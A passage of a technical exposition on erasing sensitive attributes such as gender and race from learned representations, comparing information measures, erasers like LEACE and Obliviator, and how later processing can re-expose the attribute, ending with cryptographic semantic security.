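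Suppose A is binary and balanced, and no linear rule, whatever its weights and threshold, predicts A with more than 50% accuracy. Then the two groups have the same distribution along every direction, and by the Cramér–Wold theorem they have the same distribution overall. This makes Z independent of A, with zero mutual information. So exact removal against linear observers is equivalent to independence when measured by accuracy, but much weaker when measured by log loss.

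The equivalence no longer holds once the claim allows a small gain. Suppose we extend the four-point example to 1,000 coordinates, each 1 or −1 at random, and let A depend on whether the number of −1s is even or odd. The best linear rule then predicts A correctly only 51.3% of the time, although Z still determines A completely.

### Always right and barely confident

A model can also have 100% accuracy while its log loss is almost as high as that of a fifty-fifty guess. Ravfogel and colleagues describe such a model, which always gives the correct answer a probability slightly above one half.

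A limit on the size of the weights is enough to make the V-information small. Suppose that Z is 1 for women and −1 for men, and that V contains only logistic models whose weight on Z is at most 0.04. The best of them always assigns a probability of 51% to the correct gender. Its loss is −log₂ 0.51 = 0.97 bits, so the V-information is about 0.03 bits. If the weight limit is lowered until that probability is at most 50.3%, the V-information drops to 0.009 bits and passes the threshold that Zhang and colleagues use, although Z still reveals gender exactly.

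Mutual information does not have this problem, because Fano's inequality limits every observer's accuracy when the leak is small. The argument for that limit turns each guess into a forecast with the right confidence, which a restricted family may not contain. The weight limit excludes that forecast here, and the smooth shape of the logistic curve excludes it on the four points. If V contains such a forecast for each of its predictors, the same limit on accuracy applies to V.

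A guarantee therefore has to specify its loss as well as its class of observers. The claims "no logistic model gains more than 0.01 bits about gender" and "no linear rule guesses gender correctly more than 51% of the time" can each hold when the other fails. The four points, with gender in place of "same" and "different", satisfy the claim about bits but not the one about accuracy. The reverse happens when the representation is a single number that reveals gender for 2% of the records (1 for women, −1 for men) and is 0 for everyone else. The best linear rule is right 51% of the time, so the claim about accuracy holds, but a logistic model can gain 0.02 bits, and an observer can be certain of the gender of one person in fifty.

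## Why protection does not extend to stronger observers

A guarantee against a class V covers only the predictors in V, but anyone who receives the representation can use any model. The protection against a model outside V depends on which averages the eraser has made equal between the groups.

### The equal-averages rule

Many observers compute a fixed list of features φ(z) from the representation and then fit a log-linear model to them. For a binary attribute, the model computes a score w·φ(z) + b, where w holds one fitted weight per feature and b is a fitted intercept, and converts it into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The four-point example had two observers of this kind. The one with the features z₁ and z₂ gained 0 bits, and the one that also had z₁z₂ gained 1 bit.

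An observer who can only use linear predictors on the features φ(Z) gains nothing from Z exactly when every feature has the same average in every group. *LEACE* proves this for observers who use the raw coordinates of a vector. The same proof applies here because φ(Z) is itself a vector, as long as its averages are finite.

Suppose the two groups have equal feature averages, so that their average scores are also equal. Log loss is convex in the score, so by Jensen's inequality the average loss within each group is at least the loss from giving every member that average score. The observer therefore does no better than a constant guess.

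Now suppose the two groups' feature averages differ, and let d be the list of differences. For a balanced attribute, a model with zero weights always gives each group a probability of one half. Changing the weights from zero to t·d, for a small positive number t, lowers the average loss by about t|d|²/4 nats, where |d|² is the sum of the squared differences. The observer can therefore achieve a lower loss than the zero-weight model if even one feature average differs.

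The rule assumes log loss (or another convex loss) and unrestricted weights. If observers are scored by accuracy instead, a threshold rule on the same features can still beat chance, as the one with 75% accuracy did on the four points.

### Linear observers and LEACE

A linear observer's features are the coordinates of Z, so protection requires equal group means. LEACE achieves this with a formula. Let X be the representation before erasure, μ its mean and Σ its covariance matrix. Let M be the whitening matrix, which rescales X so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. Then

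Z = X − M⁺PM(X − μ),

where M⁺ reverses the whitening and P keeps only the part of a whitened vector that lies along the directions in which the groups' means differ. LEACE whitens the record, isolates that part, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result from X.

A binary attribute has only one such direction, and if Σ is invertible the formula simplifies to

Z = X − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(X − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d],

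where d is the difference between the two group means. Every record moves along d by just enough to give all records the same value of dᵀΣ⁻¹X, the linear score that best separates the groups.

Suppose X has two coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and the group means differ only in the first coordinate. Earlier linear erasers used orthogonal projections, which here would set the first coordinate to 0. This would equalise the means, with an average squared change of 1. LEACE instead replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second, 0.8x₂. The second coordinate has the same mean in both groups, so the prediction does too, and the average squared change is only 0.36. *LEACE* proves that no other affine eraser (a linear map plus a constant) that equalises the means has a smaller average squared change.

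The group means of the four points are already equal, so LEACE subtracts nothing and returns the representation unchanged, with its full bit of information about A. On real data, as He and colleagues point out, LEACE makes the means exactly equal only for the records used to fit the eraser.

### Quadratic observers and higher moments

A quadratic observer also uses the squares and products of coordinates, zᵢzⱼ. If the groups have equal means, the averages of these products are equal exactly when the covariances are equal. The four points are not protected against a quadratic observer, because z₁z₂ averages 1 in the "same" group and −1 in the "different" group.

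An eraser can pass it by whitening each group with that group's own covariance matrix, then giving both groups a common mean and covariance. Unlike LEACE, this eraser requires the attribute of every record it edits. Simai and colleagues compare their method with an existing technique that matches means and covariances, and note that such techniques do not guarantee protection against nonlinear observers.

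Protection can fail against stronger observers, for example when the representation Z is a single number that is 1 or −1 with equal probability in one group and follows the standard normal distribution in the other.

| Feature | Average in the ±1 group | Average in the normal group |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 0 | 0 |
| Z² | 1 | 1 |
| Z³ | 0 | 0 |
| Z⁴ | 1 | 3 |
| Whether Z is exactly 1 or −1 (yes = 1, no = 0) | 1 | 0 |

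The two groups have the same mean and variance, so a quadratic observer learns 0 bits about the attribute. An observer who checks whether Z is exactly 1 or −1 learns 1 bit, because a normal variable almost never takes either value. A looser check of whether Z is within 0.01 of 1 or −1 misclassifies about 1% of the normal group and still gives 0.96 bits. A small neural network can approximate this looser check closely.

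As in the four-point example, an observer can gain accuracy even when it gains nothing in log loss. The quadratic rule "guess the ±1 group if Z² is at least 1" is right for everyone in the ±1 group and for 68% of the normal group, so it is 84% accurate overall.

An observer who can use Z⁴ also gains something, so an eraser would next have to match fourth moments. Matching moments up to any fixed degree is not enough. In the earlier example, A depends on whether the number of −1s among 1,000 random 1s and −1s is even or odd. Suppose there are n numbers instead of 1,000. Someone who sees all n can multiply them together to determine A, but someone who sees only n − 1 learns nothing about A, because the missing number is equally likely to be 1 or −1 and decides the answer. A polynomial of degree n − 1 is a sum of terms that each involve at most n − 1 of the numbers, so each term has the same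 average in both groups. Polynomial observers of degree up to n − 1 therefore gain 0 bits, and those of degree n gain 1 bit.

The number of moments to match also grows quickly with their degree. The language model BERT represents a text as 768 numbers, so a linear observer has 768 averages to compare. The squares and products of pairs add 295,296 more, and the products of three add about 76 million.

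Even matching every moment may not be enough when Z is unbounded, because two different distributions can then have all the same moments. If Z is bounded, distributions with the same moments are identical. For an unbounded example, let g(z) be the density of the lognormal distribution, the distribution of e raised to a normally distributed power. The density g(z) × (1 + sin(2π ln z)) has exactly the same moments as g(z). If one group follows the first density and the other follows the second, polynomial observers of every degree gain 0 bits, but an observer who guesses the group from the sign of sin(2π ln z) is right 66% of the time.

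### Kernels and full independence

Some infinite lists of features are rich enough that equal averages do imply independence. Kernels let a computer work with such lists without calculating each feature. A kernel is a function k(z, z′) that measures how similar two representations are, and it equals φ(z)·φ(z′) for some list of features φ. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²), corresponds to an infinite list.

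The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between the two groups' average feature vectors. Multiplying out its square gives

MMD² = k̄(1,1) + k̄(0,0) − 2k̄(1,0),

where k̄(a,a′) is the average similarity between a random member of group a and an independently chosen random member of group a′. On the four points, the linear kernel z·z′ gives zero for all three averages, so the MMD is zero. The Gaussian kernel with γ = ¼ gives an average similarity of 0.57 within each group and 0.37 between the groups, so MMD² is 0.40.

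A kernel is characteristic if two different distributions never have the same average features. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic. With such a kernel, the MMD is zero only if Z has the same distribution in both groups, which means that Z is independent of the attribute and their mutual information is zero.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) extends the idea to attributes with any number of values. It takes the covariance between every feature of Z and every feature of A, and adds up the squares. For n records the usual estimate is

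trace(KHLH)/n²,

where K is the table of similarities between the records' representations, L is the same table for their attributes, and H is a matrix that subtracts averages. If A is binary and the kernel on A is 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise, HSIC equals 2p²(1 − p)² × MMD², where p is one group's share of the records. For a balanced attribute that is MMD²/8, or 0.05 for the four points. With characteristic kernels on both sides, HSIC is zero only if Z and A are independent.

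An MMD close to zero is much weaker evidence than an MMD of exactly zero. Dividing both coordinates of the four points by 10 reduces MMD² from 0.40 to 0.0001, but anyone can reverse the division, so A remains fully recoverable. The MMD is the largest difference between the groups' average scores that any scoring function of norm 1 in the kernel's feature space can produce. The norm measures the size of the weights, so an observer with larger weights can magnify a small difference. A small MMD therefore limits only observers whose weights are bounded. To rule out this effect of scale, Akbari and colleagues normalise the representations when they train their eraser.

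### Smaller classes and larger ones

An eraser that protects against a class of observers also protects against every class contained in it, provided that both classes can return the base rate. Under that condition, V-information never decreases as the class grows, so if the larger class gains less than 0.01 bits, the smaller one does too.

For any finite list of features, Z can be protected against log-linear observers that use those features and still determine A completely. Suppose an observer uses m features, and Z has at least m + 2 different values. We can give m + 2 of these values numbers, not all zero, so that the numbers add up to zero and the sum of each feature weighted by them is also zero. This is possible because the conditions are m + 1 linear equations in m + 2 unknowns. Let the values with positive numbers occur in one group of A and those with negative numbers in the other,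 with probabilities proportional to the size of the numbers. Every feature then has the same average in both groups, so the observer gains 0 bits. But no value of Z occurs in both groups, so Z determines A.

The four points are an example of this construction with two features and four values. It also works for real data, because any 770 different BERT vectors contain two weighted groups with equal means and no vector in common. This is a version of Radon's theorem in geometry.

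The exceptions are classes for which zero gain implies independence, such as log-linear models on the features of a characteristic kernel, or neural networks with a single hidden layer and unrestricted weights. If the gain were exactly zero for either class, the representation would be protected against every observer. But training only brings the gain close to zero, and a gain that is close to zero for one class can be large for another.

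Two classes of observers may also have similar power without either containing the other. Suppose one observer's only feature is the absolute value of Z, and a quadratic observer's features are Z and Z². In the example with the normal distribution, Z and Z² have the same averages in both groups, but the absolute value averages 1 in the ±1 group and 0.80 in the normal group, so only the absolute-value observer gains anything. If the normal group is replaced by one in which Z is 0 half the time and otherwise 2 or −2 with equal probability, the absolute value averages 1 in both groups, but Z² averages 1 in the ±1 group and 2 in the new group, so only the quadratic observer gains anything. An eraser that protects against one of these observers may therefore leave the representation open to the other.

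### Attacking features trained against another class

Fairness researchers often train an encoder against an opponent that tries to predict the sensitive attribute. If the opponent's family V can return the attribute's base rate, maximising the opponent's lowest loss is the same as minimising V-information, because training the encoder does not change the lowest loss V can reach without seeing the representation Z. The resulting representation need not protect against any other family. Xu and colleagues tested this with neural networks and a kernel method.

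They used three datasets that are common in fairness research: Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute; German, a set of credit records, with age; and Heritage, a set of health records, with 18 combinations of age and gender. They compared three families of observers:

- The kernel family estimates the probability of an attribute value from the training records that have it, weighting each record by its distance from z. Its only adjustable number sets how quickly the weight changes with distance.
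- The two-layer family consists of small neural networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs.
- The three-layer family consists of deeper networks with LeakyReLU units, which pass on a small fraction of negative inputs.

Xu and colleagues trained a set of features against each family, then tested every family on every set. Each family usually extracted the least information about the attribute from the features trained against it. In their plot of the features trained against the kernel family, the groups look evenly mixed, as intended, but a two-layer network could still predict the attribute with an AUROC of 0.857, where 0.5 is chance.

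That case is a severe test of the kernel family, because an opponent with one adjustable number constrains the encoder very little. The results for the two network families are more surprising. If the three-layer networks were a stronger version of the two-layer ones, training against them should protect at least as well against two-layer attacks. Where it did not, the reason may be that the families use different units, so neither strictly contains the other at a fixed size. Or the larger opponent may have been harder to train, so the encoder faced a weaker adversary than the architecture suggests. An adversary can be too weak even within one class, as when a fresh classifier of the same design beat Elazar and Goldberg's adversary.

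The plot is weak evidence of mixing. Xu and colleagues drew it with t-SNE, which shows high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Akbari and colleagues avoid such plots when they test erasure because methods like t-SNE often distort distances and make groups look more or less separate than they are.

### Kernel erasers

To strengthen linear erasure, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues published KCE, a kernel version of RLACE, in 2022. KCE uses the same game between an eraser and a linear classifier, but in the feature space of a kernel. They found that KCE could stop a particular nonlinear observer from predicting the attribute, but the protection did not transfer to other nonlinear observers.

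As Akbari and colleagues explain, KCE and a similar method, kSAL, perform linear erasure on the kernel features φ(X). The output is again a vector with equal group averages, so linear observers in that feature space gain nothing. An observer who applies a further nonlinear function to the output may still recover the attribute, just as multiplying the coordinates recovers it from the four points. Using a characteristic kernel, such as the Gaussian, does not solve this problem. Such a kernel guarantees independence when the group averages of φ(Z) match, where Z is the final output, but KCE matches the group averages of an edited φ(X).

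### Obliviator

Obliviator, the eraser of Akbari and colleagues, targets the condition on the final output by training an encoder to minimize the HSIC between Z and A. Minimizing this alone could reduce Z to a constant, so the training also rewards a high HSIC between Z and the information worth keeping.

Obliviator alternates between two steps. In the encoder step, a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units learns to lower its output's HSIC with A while keeping HSIC high with the original representation, the input to the current round and, if labels are available, the task label W. In the refinement step, Obliviator searches the kernel's feature space for functions of Z that covary strongly with the same three variables and have zero covariance with A. The outputs of those functions become the input to the next round. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder without these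 rounds, with either one or four hidden layers, accuracy at predicting gender fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated above chance.

Computing the exact kernel for a large dataset takes too much memory, so Obliviator approximates it with random features, using 2,500 or 6,000 in the first round and 1,500 in later ones. This weakens the theoretical guarantee. Matching the averages of any fixed list of 1,500 features stops log-linear observers who use those features, but by the argument about m + 2 values, it can't by itself establish independence. Drawing different random features in each round would make it less likely that the averages match while dependence remains. The evidence that Obliviator stops other observers still has to come from experiments.

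#### How they tested it

The tests used Bias in Bios and two sets of tweets with race as the attribute. In one set the task was to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad, and in the other whether it mentioned another user. Akbari and colleagues ran ten probes on each erased representation: three training runs of a neural network with two hidden layers, and seven versions of a support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel. They reported the highest accuracy among the ten.

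Obliviator brought this accuracy close to chance on all three datasets, but the other erasers did not. The table shows how far above chance the accuracy remained with the best of the others, for representations from BERT as published ("frozen") and from a version trained further on the task ("fine-tuned").

| Dataset | Attribute | Frozen BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, mention task | Race | 12 points | 12 points |
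| Tweets, sentiment task | Race | 9 points | 13 points |
| Bias in Bios | Gender | 8 points | 14 points |

This comparison included nonlinear erasers such as FaRM and KRaM, so using a nonlinear eraser was not by itself enough to protect against nonlinear observers. In slides on the same work, Akbari and colleagues note that some nonlinear methods did worse than a linear one on Bias in Bios.

In one side experiment, neural-network probes performed at chance on the representation from the single encoder with four hidden layers, but an SVM recovered the attribute with about 80% accuracy. After the refinement step reduced the dimensions of the same representation, retrained neural networks did about as well as the SVM. The original representation therefore still contained the information, but in a form that was hard for the networks to learn from. Testing with neural-network probes alone would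 have wrongly suggested that the attribute was gone.

They also attacked the finished method with random forests and a network of five hidden layers, and neither recovered more information about gender than the original ten probes had. As erasure progressed, the network's accuracy at predicting gender fell to near chance even on the records it had trained on, which suggests that the two groups' representations had come to overlap.

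Another of their results is harder to reconcile with full independence. If the representation were independent of gender, any classifier using it would assign each profession equally often to men and women. On Bias in Bios with frozen BERT representations, the average gap between the genders fell only from 0.0204 to 0.0147. On the mention task, the gap between races fell much further, from 0.219 to 0.006. Akbari and colleagues conclude that Obliviator consistently achieves full erasure, but their probes support only the narrower claim that the specific kinds of model they tried could no longer recover the attribute.

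### What stronger protection costs

Protecting against stronger observers usually means removing more of the representation, including some information that is useful for the task. How much useful information is lost depends on how closely the attribute and the task label are related. Akbari and colleagues measured this on the happy and sad tweets, using representations from DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emojis. They varied how the two dialect groups, which stand in for race, were divided between the two sentiments. African-American English made up half of the happy tweets and half of the sad ones in the 50% version, and 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones in the 80% version.

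| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | Race accuracy cut to 75% | Race accuracy cut to 65% | Race accuracy cut to 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 74.7% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 70.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

The last three columns show sentiment accuracy after Obliviator had reduced the accuracy of race probes to the stated level. When race and sentiment were unrelated, near-complete erasure lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one percentage point. With the 80% split, sentiment accuracy fell by almost 15 points, mostly at the later stages. It had fallen by only two points when race accuracy was reduced to 75%.

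Part of that loss is unavoidable on data with the same skew, for the same reason as in the example of the surgeons. If 80% of one group's tweets are happy and 20% of the other's are, and the groups are equally large, any classifier that uses a representation with race perfectly erased is wrong at least 30% of the time. Akbari and colleagues also attribute some of the loss to estimation, because a skewed sample biases the estimate of how strongly the representation depends on race.

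The last stage of erasure also takes the most computing time. On frozen BERT representations of the biographies, without profession labels, Obliviator took 22 seconds to reduce gender prediction accuracy from 99.4% to 70%. The whole process took 483 seconds, including 324 seconds to reduce accuracy from 60% to chance.

The loss of profession accuracy varied with the language model. When Obliviator could use the profession labels, erasing gender reduced profession accuracy only a little on representations from DeepSeek, a larger model than BERT. Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and is not necessarily inherent in the real-world link between gender and profession. That may explain the difference between models, but profession and gender are correlated in the dataset, so perfect erasure must cause some errors in predicting profession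 whichever model produced the representation.

Some of Obliviator's drawbacks come from how it chooses what to keep. Simai and colleagues also use HSIC to remove the attribute, but rely on their decoder to preserve the rest. They argue that a high HSIC between X and Z is a poor guide to how much information survives. Unlike mutual information, HSIC depends on the kernel and its width, so maximising it favours representations that suit the kernel.

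Their own experiments support this on models other than BERT. On GPT-2 representations, with gender accuracy at about 58%, their eraser kept profession accuracy at about 70%, while the versions of Obliviator kept it at 56% to 65%. On DeepSeek, with gender accuracy at about 57%, their eraser kept profession accuracy at 76%, and Obliviator kept it at 50% to 70%. On a small Llama model, their eraser kept it at 81% and Obliviator at 66% to 74%, but gender accuracy was still about 63%, well above chance.

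## What happens when the representation is processed further

A guarantee against a class V of observers can fail if the representation Z is processed before an observer in V sees it. Most representations are processed further. For example, a lender's model turns Z into a decision, and the later layers of a neural network turn it into another representation. Below, t is the processing step and Y = t(Z) is its output.

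### Computation can raise V-information

If t multiplies the two coordinates of each of the four points, the result Y is 1 for every "same" point and −1 for every "different" one. For logistic models, V-information about A rises from 0 bits in Z to 1 bit in Y, while mutual information with A stays at 1 bit. V-information can therefore violate the data processing inequality, which mutual information always satisfies.

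Xu and colleagues illustrate the failure with RSA, a cipher in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the recipient holds the private key. In its basic form, a message and its encrypted version determine each other, so both have the same mutual information with any label, such as the message's topic. If V is a set of ordinary language-processing models, they can predict the topic from the message but extract almost nothing about it from the encrypted version, so decryption raises the V-information from about zero to a useful amount.

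Xu and colleagues regard it as an advantage that V-information can rise with further processing. Representation learning aims to turn raw pixels into features that make prediction easier, and a measure that could never rise would not reflect that improvement. For an eraser, this property is a weakness, because the same kind of processing can make a hidden attribute easy to predict again.

The rise has a ceiling. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a computed feature creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. If the predictors in V can return the base rate, then

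I_V(Y→A) ≤ I(Y;A) ≤ I(Z;A).

If an eraser leaves half a bit that V cannot find, some processing step might expose up to half a bit to V.

An observer without limits who holds Z can copy any observer of Y by computing Y first. An observer restricted to a class V may not be able to, because "compute Y, then predict from it" can be more complicated than any predictor in V. The data processing inequality can therefore fail because of the restriction on predictors, whatever the choice of loss. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) proves that the inequality holds for any loss with a finite set of possible actions, provided that the observer may use any decision rule. Accuracy is such a loss, so without a restriction on predictors, the best guess from Y is never more accurate than the best guess from Z.

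Even multiplying the representation by a constant can break a guarantee. Suppose again that Z is 1 for women and −1 for men, and that V contains only logistic models whose weight is at most 0.04. These models gain about 0.03 bits of information about gender from Z. If the next layer multiplies Z by 100, the same models can reach scores of 4 and −4, which correspond to a probability of 98% for the correct gender, and gain 0.97 bits.

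### Two log-linear models in a row

In a common setup, an eraser edits a representation so that log-linear models cannot predict gender from the result, Z. Someone then trains a log-linear model on Z for another task, such as deciding whether a biography describes a nurse or a physician, and this model assigns a label Y. Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether another log-linear model could predict gender from Y. Earlier researchers, including Ravfogel and Goldberg in papers they co-wrote, had assumed it could not, because the classifier trained on Z is linear.

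That assumption is correct for the classifier's scores. Each score is a linear function of Z, and linear maps keep equal group means equal, so a linear observer who sees only the scores gains nothing under log loss. But the classifier then picks the label with the highest score, which is not a linear operation, so this argument does not cover the label.

#### Classifiers with two answers

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the label from a linear yes/no classifier is also protected if the observers are limited to discretised log-linear models. Such a model uses the sign of a linear score to decide which answer gets probability δ and which gets 1 − δ. The value of δ is the same for the whole family, so a model with δ = 0.75 can be 75% sure of either answer but never 60% or 99% sure. Under their theorem, if this family's V-information about a binary attribute A is below ε for Z, it is also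 below ε for the label Y of any linear yes/no classifier applied to Z.

Since Y is a yes or a no, an observer of Y can only guess the same as the label, guess the opposite, or always give one of the two answers. Each of these rules is also a linear rule applied directly to Z, with the same two probabilities, so it already belongs to the family. The family is therefore closed under composition, and the best predictor from Z does at least as well as the best predictor from Y. The proof assumes that no record lies exactly on the classifier's boundary.

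Ordinary logistic models are not closed in this way, because their probabilities change smoothly with the score, while a yes/no label changes abruptly. On the four points, logistic models gain 0 bits about the attribute from Z but 0.31 bits from the label that the linear rule "both coordinates positive" produces.

This does not contradict the theorem, because the four points are not guarded against the discretised family. Without Z, a model with δ = 0.75 has an average loss of 1.21 bits. With the rule "both coordinates positive", which is right on three of the four points, the average loss is 0.81 bits. The family therefore gains 0.40 bits from Z. It gains the same amount from Y, and the theorem only guarantees that the gain from Y will not exceed the gain from Z.

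For a balanced attribute and any δ above one half, the family's gain is

(accuracy of the best linear rule − ½) × log₂(δ/(1 − δ)).

Guarding against this family therefore means limiting the accuracy of linear rules. If every linear rule were exactly 50% accurate, Z would be independent of A, and no label computed from Z could reveal A. The theorem is useful only when linear rules keep a small advantage, in which case it guarantees that a yes/no classifier will not increase that advantage.

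#### How often each group is selected

On the four points, the rule "both coordinates positive" selects 50% of the "same" group and 0% of the "different" group, even though the logistic V-information is 0 bits. Ravfogel and colleagues define the L1 independence gap as the difference in selection rates plus the difference in rejection rates, which here is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0.

Their bound of 4ε on this gap follows from a short calculation. Let p₁ and p₀ be the shares selected in two equally large groups. An observer who guesses "group 1" for everyone selected and "group 0" for everyone else is right with probability

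½p₁ + ½(1 − p₀) = ½ + ½(p₁ − p₀).

The observer's advantage over chance is half the difference in selection rates. The L1 gap is twice that difference, or four times the advantage (on the four points, 4 × 0.25 = 1.0). Selection rates stay within two percentage points of each other for every linear classifier only if the best linear rule is at most 51% accurate at guessing the group.

The bound requires the two groups to be the same size in the whole dataset, but not within each profession. Without this balance it can fail badly. Suppose 10% of the people are women, and Z is 1 for 90% of the women and 11% of the men, and 0 for everyone else. Guessing "woman" when Z is 1 and "man" when Z is 0 is right 89.1% of the time, while always guessing "man" is right 90% of the time. No rule based on Z beats always guessing "man", so the accuracy advantage is zero. Yet a classifier that selects everyone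 with Z = 1 selects 90% of the women and 11% of the men.

#### Classifiers with more than two answers

A classifier with K possible labels usually computes one linear score per label and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. The guarantee for labels no longer holds when K is greater than two.

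For the four points, Ravfogel and colleagues' construction uses four labels, one for each quadrant of the plane. Each label's score is α times the product of z with that quadrant's own point, where α is a positive constant. At the point (1,1), the scores are

- 2α for the label (1,1)
- 0 for the labels (1,−1) and (−1,1)
- −2α for the label (−1,−1).

With α = 3, the softmax gives the correct quadrant a probability of 99.5%, and a larger α brings it as close to 100% as one likes. Every score averages zero in both groups, so a linear observer learns nothing about the attribute from the scores. A second log-linear model, with one weight per label, gains the full bit from the label by assigning "same" to (1,1) and (−1,−1) and "different" to the other two.

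One linear yes/no rule cannot separate one pair of opposite quadrants from the other pair, because it divides the plane along a single line. The softmax distinguishes the four quadrants, and the second model then groups the opposite ones.

Ravfogel and colleagues' general theorem covers data in which several planes through the origin divide the space into regions, with A constant inside each region. However well such data are guarded against log-linear models, for any η above zero some softmax classifier with one label per region produces labels with V-information about A above 1 − η bits. The classifier uses one vector perpendicular to each plane. The weights for a region are the sum of these vectors, with each vector's sign chosen so that it points to the region's side of its plane. For a point in that region, every plane separating it from another region raises its score relative to the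 other's, and the remaining planes have no effect on the difference, so the correct region always has the highest score.

Real data are unlikely to meet the theorem's condition exactly, but a softmax can also exploit representations that do not. Choose K reference vectors r₁ to r_K and let the score for label k be

2rₖ·z − |rₖ|².

A softmax classifier can give class k the score 2rₖ·z − |rₖ|², where rₖ is a reference vector. This score is linear in z apart from a constant, and it equals |z|² − |z − rₖ|², so the class with the highest score is the one whose reference vector is nearest to z. If Z takes finitely many values and each of them is a reference vector, the predicted label identifies Z exactly. A log-linear observer of the label can then use any information about A that an eraser has left in Z. For such representations, only independence between Z and A protects against softmax classifiers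 of every size.

The attacker often needs far fewer labels than Z has values. In the example with 1,000 coordinates, A depends on whether c, the number of −1s, is even or odd, and c is a linear function of Z. A softmax with labels 0 to 1,000 can give each label k the score 2kc − k². It then always picks k = c, and whether that label is even or odd gives A. The same method needs only three labels for the four points.

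#### The test on biographies

Ravfogel and colleagues tested both results on Bias in Bios. They took BERT's vector for each biography, compressed it to 256 numbers and used RLACE to remove gender. They fitted everything on 255,710 biographies and kept 98,344 for testing.

For the test with two answers, they drew 15 random pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse or professor and attorney, and for each pair estimated the V-information about gender in three things:

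- the original vectors, before erasure
- the labels of a classifier trained to tell the two professions apart
- the labels of a yes/no classifier trained to reveal gender as well as possible.

The estimates used probabilities discretised after training and were repeated for many values of δ. For some values of δ, the original vectors carried by far the most information about gender. The classifiers trained to reveal gender extracted a smaller but nonzero amount. The profession classifiers leaked much less than either.

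Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the leak through the gender-seeking classifiers to RLACE's solution not generalising perfectly to new records. The four points suggest another possible cause. RLACE protects against ordinary log-linear models, but a threshold rule can extract information from a representation even when those models gain exactly none.

The test with more answers used a softmax with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 labels, followed by a second log-linear model that predicted gender from the softmax output. The two were trained together on the erased vectors. Training used the softmax probabilities, because picking the most probable label has no useful gradient. At test time the second model received only the most probable label, and the loss did not increase. Four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all the information about gender.

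These labels were unrelated to professions. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find a small set of labels that reveal gender, which matters when someone who holds the erased vectors is looking for gender. But a classifier trained to recognise 28 occupations would not necessarily reveal gender as much. Ravfogel and colleagues make this distinction, and the two kinds of classifier differed greatly in the paper's two-answer tests.

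### When a guarantee survives processing

The general condition is short. Let T be the set of processing steps that anyone may apply to Z, and let U be the class of observers who may see the results. Suppose that V contains every step in T followed by every observer in U, and that both classes can return the base rate. Then

I_U(t(Z)→A) ≤ I_V(Z→A)

for every t in T. The proof is the copying argument again: each combination of a step and an observer is now a predictor in V, so the lowest loss in V already takes it into account.

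The table applies the condition to several kinds of processing.

| Processing step | Observer of the result | What V must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Any linear map | Logistic models | Logistic models |
| A linear yes/no rule | Discretised log-linear models | Discretised log-linear models |
| The winning label of a K-class softmax | Log-linear models on the label | Networks with one hidden layer that picks one of K labels |
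| Squares and products of coordinates | Quadratic models | Polynomial models up to degree four |
| A circuit of size t | Circuits of size up to s | Circuits of size up to s + t |
| Any function | Any predictor | Every predictor |

In the first two rows and the last, V does not need to be larger than the class of observers. In the other rows it does, and another processing step would require an even larger class. In the example with a ±1 group and a normal group, Z does not help quadratic models. If the next layer outputs Z², a quadratic model can use the square of that output, Z⁴, whose average differs between the two groups.

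The row on circuits allows for this by limiting the amount of processing. *Fully Quantum Computational Entropies* (2025) defines the uncertainty that remains for an observer limited to quantum circuits of a given size, and its data processing property also depends on the size of the circuit that does the processing. The practical equivalent for an eraser is to test it with a larger model than any observer is expected to use. If recipients may add two layers before applying a two-layer probe for gender, the guarantee should cover four-layer networks.

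Closure protects only against the processing steps in T. Polynomial models of unlimited degree are closed under composition, since a polynomial of a polynomial is a polynomial. In the lognormal example, they all gain 0 bits from z, but they can gain information after a processing step computes sin(2π ln z), which is not a polynomial.

Someone who releases a representation usually cannot control T. He and colleagues assume that an attacker who obtains the shared X-ray representations may use any class of model, so for such a release V must contain every model an attacker could train. The problem is simpler for a lender who keeps Z private and publishes only the yes/no decisions Y, because the selection rates and group sizes determine exactly how much Y reveals about A.

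Within a single neural network, T is known because it consists of the remaining layers. Those layers are nonlinear, so after linear erasure at one layer, the next could make the attribute available to linear models again. The experiment in *LEACE* that removed grammatical information edited every layer, so each edit removes any linear signal that has reappeared since the previous one. Between edits, each layer can still use nonlinear traces of the attribute.

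### How cryptographers limit the observer

Cryptographers also protect secrets against a restricted class of observers, and their guarantees still hold after further processing. They started from the stricter standard, perfect secrecy, which Claude Shannon defined in 1949. It requires that after an enemy intercepts an encrypted message, each possible message is exactly as probable as it was before. If A is the message and Z is the intercepted text, this means A and Z have zero mutual information.

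Perfect secrecy requires a secret key at least as long as the message, as in the one-time pad. Suppose someone encrypts a long English letter with a 128-bit key. An observer with unlimited computing power could try all 2¹²⁸ keys. Almost all would give gibberish, so the one readable result would be the letter. The encrypted text therefore carries nearly all the information in the letter, although nobody could finish the search in practice.

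*Probabilistic Encryption* (1984) replaced the unlimited observer with one whose computing resources are polynomially bounded, so that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. Goldwasser and Micali proved that, if a particular mathematical problem is hard, it is hard on average for such an observer to extract any information about a message from its encryption, whatever the set of possible messages and their probabilities.

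The standard that came out of this work is semantic security. Let M be the message, Z its encrypted form and f any function of the message, such as the sender's gender. Every polynomial-time observer must satisfy

P(observer finds f(M) from Z) ≤ P(best guess of f(M) without Z) + a negligible amount.

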